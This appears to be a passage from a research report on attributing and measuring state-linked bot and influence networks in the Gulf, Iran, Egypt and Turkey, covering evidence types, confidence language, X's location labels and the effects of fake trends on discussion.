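| Religious posts in 15 state-linked datasets | Matched texts to scripture, filtered by political names, then coded | Support for rulers, attacks on rival states |
| Supporters of Iran's government, 2022 | Coded 6,170 popular posts | Insults to protesters, praise for the state, conspiracy theories |
| PRISONBREAK, 2025 | Read the posts and watched the videos | An uprising in Iran, Evin prison |
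| Fake Israelis, 2025–26 | Read the posts of suspicious profiles | Netanyahu, the election, emigration, war damage |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, 2026 | Read the operator's instructions and drafts | The Brotherhood, Sudan, critics of the UAE |
| Advertising against Qatar, 2023–26 | Catalogued the advertisements | Hostages, Qatari investments, the "Islamisation" of Europe |

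## How researchers decide who runs a network

A network's topics suggest who would want it, but the same topics could suit a government, a company it hired or a supporter acting independently. *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* (Stamos, 2018), written while Stamos was Facebook's security chief, separates finding the people who operate the accounts from finding the sponsor they work for. Evidence that identifies the operators often reveals little about the sponsor.

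The kinds of evidence in this region's cases differ mainly in how directly they link a network to its sponsor. From weakest to strongest, they are content, shared behaviour, a platform's private signals, an operator's requests to an AI model, and records of contracts and payments. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, where they describe financial evidence as often the strongest and also the hardest to get. The ranking of AI companies' evidence is less certain because there are so few cases.

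### Content that suits a government

Knowing who benefits from a network's posts is not enough to identify who runs it, because several parties usually benefit. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, described an operation called Red Card that supported Qatar and attacked Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Iran. Its posts would have pleased Qatar's government, but they would look the same if a marketing firm or an admirer had paid for them.

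Similar content is also weak evidence that two networks have the same operator. DFRLab's *UAE Facebook pages targeted Qatar and Muslim Brotherhood* examined pages that promoted a website accusing Qatar of indirectly supporting the groups behind the September 11 attacks. A network that Facebook had earlier removed and attributed to Newave, an Emirati firm, had spread the same narratives. But such accusations had been common in the region since 2017, so the match alone would not show that Newave was involved again.

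Content is also the easiest thing to imitate. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) warns of "false flag" campaigns, in which one country makes its campaign look like another's. Facebook decided in 2018 not to comment publicly on governments' motives, because it had no spies or intercepted messages to judge them by.

### Shared timing, wording and reposters

Shared behaviour is good evidence that accounts belong together. Outside researchers found most of the networks in the region this way, and others can check their findings if the posts are still available. But Smith and colleagues think behaviour alone rarely shows who is responsible.

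Rented bots are the clearest example of why it is hard to tell who runs a network, because two strangers can pay the same seller. The reposts show that somebody paid, but outsiders can't see the seller's customer list. The buyer may even be an opponent who wants the campaign to look fake.

Operators can also copy one another's methods. In July 2018 Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts that behaved much like those of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company behind many fake American accounts in 2016. A known IRA account had been an administrator of one of the pages, but Facebook did not name who was responsible. Stamos explained that another group could have learned the IRA's methods because Facebook and others had publicised them, and that real political groups had also dealt with IRA accounts without knowing it.

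Stamos gives more weight to signs that two groups share secrets, such as when both have the same stolen documents before anyone has published them. This is why the minutes around the bombing of Evin prison are important evidence in the PRISONBREAK case.

### What only the platform can see

A platform has the internet addresses, phone numbers, emails and payment cards behind its accounts. Microsoft's list of evidence that platforms hold also includes account opening dates. Jones could find his spikes in account openings only because Twitter published those dates for every account.

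Private signals identify machines and accounts more reliably than they identify the people using them. Operators often work through commercial servers or hacked computers, so Stamos warns that the owner of an IP address used to register a fake account may have had nothing to do with the account. A phone number can belong to whoever sold the account.

A company also sees only its own service, and two companies can reach different conclusions about related accounts. For the pro-American network exposed in 2022, Twitter gave the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain, while Meta gave only the United States. Neither named an organisation, according to Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO), which received the posts and had to do their own investigation. They linked one group of accounts to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, an overt US government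 messaging campaign.

Nobody outside the company can repeat its attribution work, so readers have to judge the company's record and motives. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken*, which presents an earlier study by Pamment and Smith, quotes an argument that this should worry the companies too, because they need outside researchers capable of testing their attributions if they want people to see those attributions as objective.

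### An operator's requests to an AI model

An AI company can read an operator's conversations with its chatbot, which show what the operator is trying to do more directly than any other source. But an operator like the one behind GTG-84002 can exaggerate to a chatbot as easily as to a person. An operator who expects the company to read the conversations could also falsely name another government in them.

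Outsiders can check only what a network's operators post publicly, not their chats with an AI model. DFRLab followed up a network that OpenAI had exposed in 2024 and found, for instance, two accounts on X that had posted duplicate replies seconds apart, with the same hashtag and the same probably AI-generated image. Such findings confirm that the network existed and that its accounts worked together, but they cannot be used to check OpenAI's evidence about who typed the requests.

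### Contracts, advertisements and court records

A contract or bank transfer can link an operator to a sponsor by name. Few of these records become public. Anyone can check those that do, but they often lead only to a middleman.

LT Media, the Vietnamese marketing firm, was the middleman for some of the pages attacking Qatar. Its representative said he had sold them over Telegram. He also told the news agency AFP that hackers had taken over his account, according to Al-Monitor. Neither explanation would identify the buyer. Meta, which had taken payment for the advertisements, said it did not know who was behind them either, according to Jones.

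When a contractor has several clients, proving that it owned the accounts does not prove who ordered any particular post. Smaat's accounts, for example, defended both a doughnut chain and the Saudi crown prince.

One advantage of court records is that defendants can challenge them. But a court considers only the charges before it, so the Twitter spying trial did not settle who paid for Smaat's bots.

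### A country, a firm or an official

Smith and colleagues distinguish four levels of precision in attributing an operation. At the first, an investigator knows only the country it was run from. At the second, they can connect people involved in it to an organisation, and at the third, they can tie that organisation to a government, for example through a procurement contract. At the most precise level, they can name the individuals and the authority they worked under.

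When a report names a country as the origin of a network, readers may think it means the country's government. Meta's *Q2 2024 Adversarial Threat Report* (2024) announced six new operations from Russia, Vietnam and the United States. The campaign against Qatar was presumably the Vietnamese one, but LT Media was only a middleman, and nobody has suggested that Vietnam's government wanted to insult the emir.

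Even a proven link to a government can reflect different degrees of state involvement. Smith and colleagues adapt a ten-step scale that the security scholar Jason Healey designed for cyberattacks. It starts with governments that try to stop an operation and ends with those whose own staff carry it out. In between are operations that a state ignores, encourages, helps to shape, coordinates or orders, and one step covers officials who act without their government's approval. Twitter's statement that El Fagr took direction from the Egyptian government would put that network at "state-ordered". The public evidence shows only that El Fagr is a newspaper loyal to the government, which would also fit "state-encouraged" or "state-ignored".

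The table gives the best evidence in each case, and how far it reaches:

| Case | Best evidence | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| #Syria, 2011 | A company's marketing page | A Bahraini firm for the photograph accounts, which it partly disputed |
| Syrian botnet, 2012 | Shared behaviour | One controller, unnamed |
| #bahrain, 2016 | Shared behaviour | One network, probably Saudi |
| Qatar crisis, 2017 | Shared behaviour | Bots on both sides, sponsors unknown |
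| Smaat, 2019 | Platform signals, with some support from court filings | A Saudi firm; state involvement likely |
| DotDev, 2019 | Platform signals | A firm in the UAE and Egypt |
| El Fagr, 2020 | Platform signals and the paper's own accounts | A newspaper; government orders unproven |
| Turkey, 2020 | Platform signals | The ruling party's youth wing |
| Iranian networks, 2018–21 | Platform signals | Iran; the office responsible is mostly unclear |
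| PRISONBREAK, 2025 | Shared behaviour, especially timing | Probably Israel; no agency named |
| Fake Israelis, 2025–26 | Profile errors and shared groups | Iran for most, Russia for some |
| GTG-84002, 2026 | Requests to an AI model | Emirati officials as intended readers |
| Advertising against Qatar, 2023–26 | Production files and advertising records | Probably people in Israel; client unknown |

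### "Linked to", "consistent with" and "high confidence"

"Consistent with" is the most cautious of the usual phrases for attributing a network. It means the evidence does not contradict an explanation, though it may also fit others. "Linked to" has no fixed meaning and can cover anything from a shared phone number to a signed contract, so readers need to find out what the link is. "Originating in" refers only to a place.

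Microsoft takes its definition of "high confidence" from US intelligence agencies. It means that the information is good enough for a solid judgement, which may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible but too thin or too poorly corroborated for high confidence, and low confidence means that it is fragmentary or comes from doubtful sources.

These confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the conclusion. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Smith and colleagues nevertheless match the two in a comparison of scales, where "high confidence" covers scores of 60 to 79 out of 100 and "very high" begins at 80. Microsoft's definitions have no "very high" level. The phrase may therefore mean something different in Anthropic's report on the UAE than in someone else's, and Smith and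 colleagues recommend that every organisation define its terms.

They also recommend giving a range of confidence levels where parts of a network differ. For Smaat, an investigator might have high confidence in the firm's role but only moderate confidence in the state's. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) adds that confidence should be assessed separately from severity. Weak signs of an attack on an election may justify close monitoring straight away, but the severity of the threat should not raise an investigator's confidence in the evidence.

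Researchers' caveats tend to disappear as a finding spreads. YAC News reported that Jones and Dsouza had not identified the client of the campaign against Qatar, but its headline began "Israel pushed". After leaving Facebook, Stamos said that "the sexiest explanation is usually not true" in First Draft's *Facebook's ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*.

### What outsiders lost in 2023

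Until February 2023, a sceptic with some programming skill could test much of a researcher's case against a Twitter network for free. Small checks are still affordable. At X's current price, collecting about 147,000 posts, as many as in Jones's nine Qatar samples combined, would cost about $730. The 5.6 million posts that Dehghan and colleagues collected about Iran's protests would cost $28,000 and take about two months to download. Researchers need large collections to notice a network nobody has reported or to find out how ordinary users behave, so the price affects discovery more than checking.

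Researchers also cannot recover removed posts by paying for them. Twitter's public archives used to preserve some of the posts from accounts it suspended, but outsiders now have to copy posts before X removes the accounts. Smith and colleagues say that limits on data access in 2024 and 2025 have hindered open-source investigations of social media and messaging platforms generally.

### X's country labels

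On 21 November 2025, X began to roll out a panel called "About this account". It shows the country where an account is based, when it joined and how often it has changed its username, according to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025). It also shows how the account connects to X, such as through the web or a particular country's app store, according to Indicator's *What investigators need to know about X's new "About this account" feature*. The panel gave outsiders a rough version of location data that only the company had held before.

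Users soon found from X's location panel that many accounts posing as American supporters of Donald Trump were based abroad. heise online's *Microblogging service X* reports that X paused the panel and quickly restored it. Some labels were wrong, and Fortune (2025) reports that the panel placed the American author Hank Green in Japan. According to Social Media Today, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an old method of estimating location and said the country of creation was also wrong for some older accounts, particularly those whose owners had used a VPN. People also faked screenshots of labels to discredit others, so researchers should check the panel itself.

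X updates the location shown on an account on a delayed and random schedule to protect privacy, according to Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything*. A label may therefore be out of date. On some accounts, X adds a warning that a VPN may have made the country inaccurate.

The labels work best as a check on accounts that researchers already suspect. Darren Linvill, who found the first PRISONBREAK accounts, had long suspected that some supposed Britons posting about Scottish independence were working for Iran. When he looked them up, the panel for one read "Connected via Iran Android App" (Huo, 2025). Because his suspicion predated the label, this is useful evidence that the account was run from Iran, though not from any particular office there.

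Published uses of country labels have mostly concerned accounts posing as Americans and Britons, and no researcher appears to have reported testing the labels on a Gulf bot network. They would help most with accounts that pretend to be in another country, such as the supposed Qataris who used "Our hearts are with Tamim but not the two Hamads" in 2018. A Saudi label on an account that praises the Saudi government would add almost no information, since a volunteer, an employee and a bot in Riyadh would all have one. A genuine protester in Iran who uses a VPN may well have a foreign label.

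The labels also expose real people, and Human Rights Watch warns that they could help governments pursue critics abroad. An anonymous Saudi critic is easier to find if the label shows a small country, and is within reach of the police if it shows Saudi Arabia.

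## What bot activity does to the discussion it amplifies

A government can pay for a network that nobody listens to, so knowing who runs it does not show how much it mattered. Researchers have measured networks' influence in five ways, and a network can score high on one measure and low on another. The table applies all five to the invented hashtag praising the higher petrol price, which 10,000 accounts have used in 20,000 posts.

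| Measure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Bot share | Bots are 5% of the accounts and wrote 20% of the posts |
| Reposts received | Sixty prominent people received 75% of the reposts, and the bots' own posts received less than 1% |
| Place on the trending list | Third, for an hour |
| Pickup by people and the press | 200 people who followed nobody on the hashtag joined in, and one newspaper ran a story |
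| Change of opinion | 30% of the public approved of the price rise before and after, but the share who thought most other people approved rose from 25% to 35% |

A journalist would call the campaign marginal after seeing only the first row, but a success after seeing only the third.

### Bot share on a hashtag for the crown prince

In February 2021 the US government published its assessment that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had personally ordered Khashoggi's killing. Saudi users responded with the hashtag "We Are All Mohammed bin Salman", and Jones and other researchers soon found thousands of bots promoting hashtags in his support. Leber and Abrahams (2021), in *Saudi Twitter blew up with support for the crown prince*, counted about 8,600 accounts in coordinated networks on the largest hashtag, at most 4% of its roughly 250,000 participants. The low share fits their finding that bots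 are rarer on larger hashtags.

A low bot share over a hashtag's whole life doesn't show that bots were unimportant at the start, because it can take very few accounts to make a hashtag trend. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (Elmas, 2023) reports that in February 2023, 200 bots posted the Turkish slogan "Elon Musk ruined Twitter" within one minute, and it reached first place on the trending list in Turkey and eighth worldwide. The Saudi hashtag had more than forty times as many bots. If they posted first, they could have put it on the trending list before most of the 250,000 people arrived. But the country's best-known pro-government accounts also supported the hashtag, so it would probably have trended without the bots.

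### Who receives the reposts

Jones and Abrahams found that almost 90% of the posts on hashtags about the Qatar crisis were word-for-word reposts. Fewer than 30% of users wrote anything of their own, and the top 2% of those writers, or about 0.6% of all users, drove roughly 75% of the conversation.

The bots mostly reposted these prominent people instead of trying to talk to anyone. During President Trump's visit to the region in May 2017, for example, they promoted his pro-Saudi posts. This makes sense for an operator, because a bot with nine followers will persuade few people on its own, but a thousand of them can make a well-known person's post look more popular than it is.

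Reposts were similarly concentrated on other hashtags. MERIP reports that reposts made up 92% of posts on the main Arabic hashtag about Khashoggi in the weeks after his murder. More than 365,000 users took part, and fifty of them received 53% of the reposts. One account, Monther72, received 8%. On "We Are All Mohammed bin Salman", just over 1% of users received 80% of the reposts.

These figures do not show how much of the concentration the bots caused. Real people also repost celebrities, and a few accounts can control a hashtag without any bots. When Iraq shut down the internet during the protests of October 2019, users abroad took over the Iraqi hashtags. The three most influential accounts on "Iraq Rises Up" in its first weeks all supported Saudi Arabia.

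In *A Storm of Tweets*, Leber and Abrahams describe three ways states manipulated Twitter during the Qatar crisis. Officials posted themselves, governments pressured or won over influential users offline, and operators mass-produced posts with bots. They argue that the aim was to get real supporters to join in. The pressure on influential users may include blackmail. MERIP reports that the dissident Omar Abdulaziz says as many as thirty government critics have told him they posted in the government's favour because they were blackmailed with material from hacked phones. Their posts would look like the sincere opinions of popular people.

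Barrie and Siegel (2021), in *Kingdom of Trolls?*, compared the accounts in Twitter's archives of state-linked Saudi activity with four samples of Saudi users. The state-linked accounts received less engagement, such as likes and reposts, than the average user, and about as much as news accounts. A few influential accounts attracted most of it. However, Smaat's accounts mostly posted prayers, sport and advertising, so average engagement across all their posts is a poor measure of how the political ones did. It also leaves out any reposts they gave to other accounts.

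### How operators made trends in Turkey

Turkey has the clearest evidence that bots can create a trend without any prior discussion. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that began in 2015. Hundreds of accounts post the same slogan within a few minutes, each surrounding it with random words from a Turkish dictionary, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel". The accounts then delete the posts, usually within ten minutes. Twitter updated its trending list every five minutes but did not check whether the posts it had counted still existed, so the slogan stayed on the list after they were gone.

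Deleting the posts helps the operator in two ways. Anyone who clicks on the new trend finds almost no posts, so the customer who paid for it can post first. The operator can also use accounts stolen from real people, who may never notice. To test this, the researchers opened an account and gave its password to a website that promised free followers. In six months, the account posted and deleted 563 times without any action by the researchers.

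To find fake trends, Elmas and colleagues used a public 1% sample of Twitter that also recorded deletions. They looked for slogans with at least four deleted posts of random dictionary words in the sample, which implies about 400 across Twitter. In data from June 2015 to September 2019, they found 19,485 slogans and about 108,000 accounts that had promoted them. In the summer of 2019, fake trends made up 47.5% of Turkey's daily top five trends on average. The share peaked at 68.4% on 19 June, four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election.

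The researchers also compared the fake trends with others on the list:

| | Fake trends | Other trends |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from typical early post to the list | About 5 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Median time on the list, for trends that entered in the top ten | 105 minutes | 60 minutes |

In 90.6% of the fake trends, posts that were later deleted made up at least half of the discussion before the slogan reached the trending list. The researchers conclude that the bots created these trends from scratch. Some of the slogans may have attracted interest earlier, but in 70.6% of the cases every earlier post in the sample had already been deleted when the slogan trended. The researchers could argue for only 3.7% of the cases that bots had merely promoted an existing trend.

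Most customers for fake trends were not political. Of 6,566 fake trends from 2019, the largest identifiable group was 2,131 illicit advertisements, mainly for betting sites. Another 1,219 were appeals to the government, such as for jobs for food engineers, and 802 were about party politics. One group of bots promoted 80 slogans for the ruling party and 80 for the main opposition, so the operators were evidently selling a service to both.

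### What a place on the trending list adds

Because nobody had been discussing these slogans, researchers could use them to measure the effect of the trending list by itself. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) examines 418 of the Turkish trends from July 2019 and 75 campaigns from India's 2019 election. In the Indian campaigns, volunteers for the ruling party copied prepared posts at an agreed time, and 62 of the 75 hashtags trended. The researchers excluded the posts that had made the hashtags trend and looked at who joined afterwards.

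If a user had posted the hashtag after somebody they followed had used it, Schlessinger and colleagues assumed that the user had learned of it from that person. If nobody they followed had used it, they assumed that the user had seen it on the trending list. They then estimated how posting changed when the hashtag reached the list:

log(expected posts) = α + λD + τt + γ(D × t) + βE

E is the number of posts by people who had seen the hashtag through somebody they followed, t is time, and D is 0 before the hashtag trends and 1 while it is trending. α is the starting level, which differs for each hashtag. λ is the jump when the hashtag reaches the trending list, and γ shows whether the effect then grows or fades. A λ of 0.47 would mean 60% more posts, because e^0.47 is about 1.6, and a λ of 0.83 would mean 130% more.

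Posting increased by 60% to 130%, but this was only about one extra post a minute. The effect faded quickly, and even if it had lasted for the 105 minutes that a fake trend typically spent on the trending list, it would have added only about a hundred posts. Reaching the top ten added about 4%, too little to distinguish from chance. Most people who used the hashtags had probably learned of them from accounts they followed.

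These estimates may be too low. One of the Indian party's accounts had 17.4 million followers. Once that account used a hashtag, the researchers counted any follower who later posted the hashtag as having learned of it from the account, even if the follower had seen it on the trending list. They also could not count people who read a trend, or liked a post about it, without using the hashtag.

Users who seemed to have found a hashtag through the list were less active and had fewer followers than the others, but they spread it to new circles. In the Indian data, about 40% of their followers first saw the hashtag through them, compared with 20% for users who had learned of it from someone they followed. For an operator who wants to reach people outside a party's usual supporters, this reach may be more useful than one would guess from the number of posts.

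Hashtags also differed much more in size than the averages suggest. The 418 Turkish hashtags drew about three million posts, a mean of roughly 7,200 each, but the median was 693. A few must have become very large while most stayed small.

### From a fake trend to real attention

Results varied widely, as three of the Turkish trends show. An advertisement for a café in Samsun attracted only bots. A slogan supporting Ekrem Imamoglu, the opposition candidate for mayor of Istanbul, began with bots, but popular users adopted it and received many reposts. "Syrians Get Out", from September 2018, caused a national controversy.

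Newspapers also treated some fake trends as popular movements. During the dispute over the Istanbul election, pro-government groups pushed the slogan "Because They Stole", which accused Imamoglu's side of stealing votes. His rival, Binali Yildirim, joined the campaign, and a mainstream news channel reported huge support for it on social media. Yildirim later called the campaign "an operation to create a perception". The slogan would probably have reached the news anyway because the ruling party's candidate repeated it, so it is weaker evidence of the bots' effect than "Syrians Get Out", which Elmas and colleagues do not trace to any party.

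Several academic works made the same mistake as the newspapers and treated "Syrians Get Out" as something the public had started. One said that social media users had launched it out of fear of a new wave of migration. Anyone who collected the posts later would have found only those of real users, because the bots had deleted theirs. In the Gulf, BBC Arabic similarly repeated the invented story about soldiers' pay.

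### Organised supporters in Egypt

In April 2016 President Sisi said he could influence what people discussed on social media with "electronic brigades". Darwish and colleagues tried to measure how much such groups influenced ordinary users. They called the members "seminar users", after callers to radio shows who learned at a seminar what to say. The term is similar in meaning to the Egyptian "electronic committees", but it also covers people who act alone.

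The researchers trained a program to recognise such accounts, mainly by how often they posted hashtags, links and reposts and by how narrow their subjects were. It flagged 1,839 of the 7,427 users who often mentioned Sisi, about 25%. The flagged users wrote about a third of the posts that mentioned him, and 492 of them supported him while 1,347 opposed him.

They then listed the 100 hashtags that best fitted a campaign in each group and checked how many were also among ordinary users' top hashtags:

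| | Sisi's promoters | His organised opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtags also popular with ordinary users | 10% | 29% |
| Average rank among ordinary users | 46.1 | 22.6 |
| Ordinary users' posts for each organised post | 9.0 | 1.6 |

The researchers conclude that organised users often succeed in influencing the wider discussion, and that Sisi's opponents did so more successfully than his promoters. But they note that the opponents outnumbered the promoters 2.7 to 1, that the promoters often posted about the UAE instead of Egypt, and that either group may have adopted hashtags that were already popular.

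The comparison is also weakened because about 85% of the ordinary users opposed Sisi too, so they would have shared more hashtags with his organised opponents even without any influence. The program also missed many organised users. In a manual check of 50 accounts, 20 appeared to be organised, but the program had found only 11 of them and wrongly flagged three others. About a quarter of the accounts it classed as ordinary in that sample were therefore organised, so some of the overlap may come from organised users sharing hashtags with one another.

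The evidence that members of each side worked together is better, though still indirect. Darwish and colleagues compared how often users posted each hashtag and found tight groups of users with very similar habits. Sisi's promoters fell into an Egyptian, a Saudi and an Emirati group. His opponents included three Egyptian groups, a group hostile to Iran, supporters of the Islamic State and some spammers. Campaign hashtags usually lasted only a day or two. Sisi's promoters reposted one Emirati account 33,229 times, more than three times as often as any other account. Users following instructions would produce these patterns, but so would friends who read the same few accounts.

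The two sides shared only nine of their top 100 hashtags, and seven of those concerned news of general interest, such as a fire in Dubai. Their posts were therefore unlikely to reach their opponents or change their minds.

### Evidence about opinion

None of these studies surveyed people about their opinions. Elmas and colleagues say that the effect of fake trends on the public is unclear because outsiders cannot measure how many people read them. Schlessinger and colleagues point out that only the social media companies know who saw what.

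The Çiftlik Bank fraud comes closer to showing an effect on behaviour. The Turkish company, which claimed to be expanding a farming business, bought fake trends 29 times, including one announcing the opening of a new facility, and took $129 million from investors before its head fled in March 2018. The investors acted on a false impression of the company, but nobody has shown how many of them had seen the trends.

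Political bots could also change what people think others believe without changing their own opinions, which is what networks that fake agreement try to do. Jones and Abrahams presume that much of the propaganda against Qatar was meant for people in the blockading countries, where the blockade had separated families and disrupted jobs. If so, the fact that many Qataris mocked "Leave Tamim" does not show that the campaign failed.

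A survey could test whether bot-driven hashtags change how people perceive public opinion. It would show participants a trending list, with a bot-driven hashtag included for a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone what share of their compatriots agreed with the hashtag's slogan. In Saudi Arabia, this question would probably get more honest answers than asking people for their own opinion, because guessing what others think is less dangerous. The survey still would not show whether these perceptions had kept anyone away from a protest.

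### Whether the bots or the interest came first

Bots may create interest in a subject, or their operators may target subjects that already interest people, and both can happen with the same hashtag. Bots started "Syrians Get Out", but it spread because many Turks already resented Syrian refugees. A useful test of whether bots created interest therefore has to track discussion of the subject in any wording, as well as the hashtag.

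The simplest test of whether bots started a discussion or joined one is timing. Researchers would count ordinary users' posts about the subject minute by minute, and note when the first bots posted and when the hashtag reached the trending list. If ordinary posts were already rising before the bots arrived, the interest came first. In the Turkish data, the bots clearly came first for the slogans themselves, since there were usually few or no earlier posts. In the Gulf the evidence is mixed. Suspicious accounts dominated the first wave of "We demand the closing of the channel of pigs", but news sites and media figures led the early reposts on "Agents of the Embassies". Even a clear order does not prove cause, because bots and people may be reacting to the same news at different speeds.

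Removing a network is a better test. Suppose that, before a suspension, ordinary users posted 1,000 times a day about the subject the bots were pushing and 1,000 times a day about a similar subject the bots ignored. Afterwards, they posted 600 times a day about the first and 900 about the second. Judging by the second subject, 100 of the 400 lost posts would have disappeared anyway, so the bots had probably been prompting about 300 posts a day.

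None of these studies compared what real users discussed with and without the bots, although Twitter's purges in Turkey provided several opportunities. Elmas found that fake trends made up an average of 30% of the daily top five between January and November 2021. More than 10,000 of the bots stopped working around the end of that period, and the share fell to 10% by March 2022. It rose to 20% by November 2022, after operators brought in replacements, often accounts opened more than a year earlier. This shows that the purges worked for a few months and that the bots were producing the trends, but not whether real users talked about anything different while the bots were gone. Posts on the hashtag attacking Libya's prime minister also fell after Twitter removed the accounts behind it, but the fall may only reflect the loss of those accounts' own posts.

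A third test would pair hashtags on similar subjects, from the same country and hour, with the same number of early posts by ordinary users, and check whether the one that bots pushed grew more. Elmas and colleagues found 1,085 hashtags that bots had promoted in Turkey without getting them onto the trending list that day or the next. Some of these probably failed because the operator used too few accounts or because they contained insults that Twitter's filters blocked, so they are a poor match for the successful ones. Comparing hashtags that only just reached the list with those that only just missed it would be fairer, but Twitter gave researchers only the top fifty.
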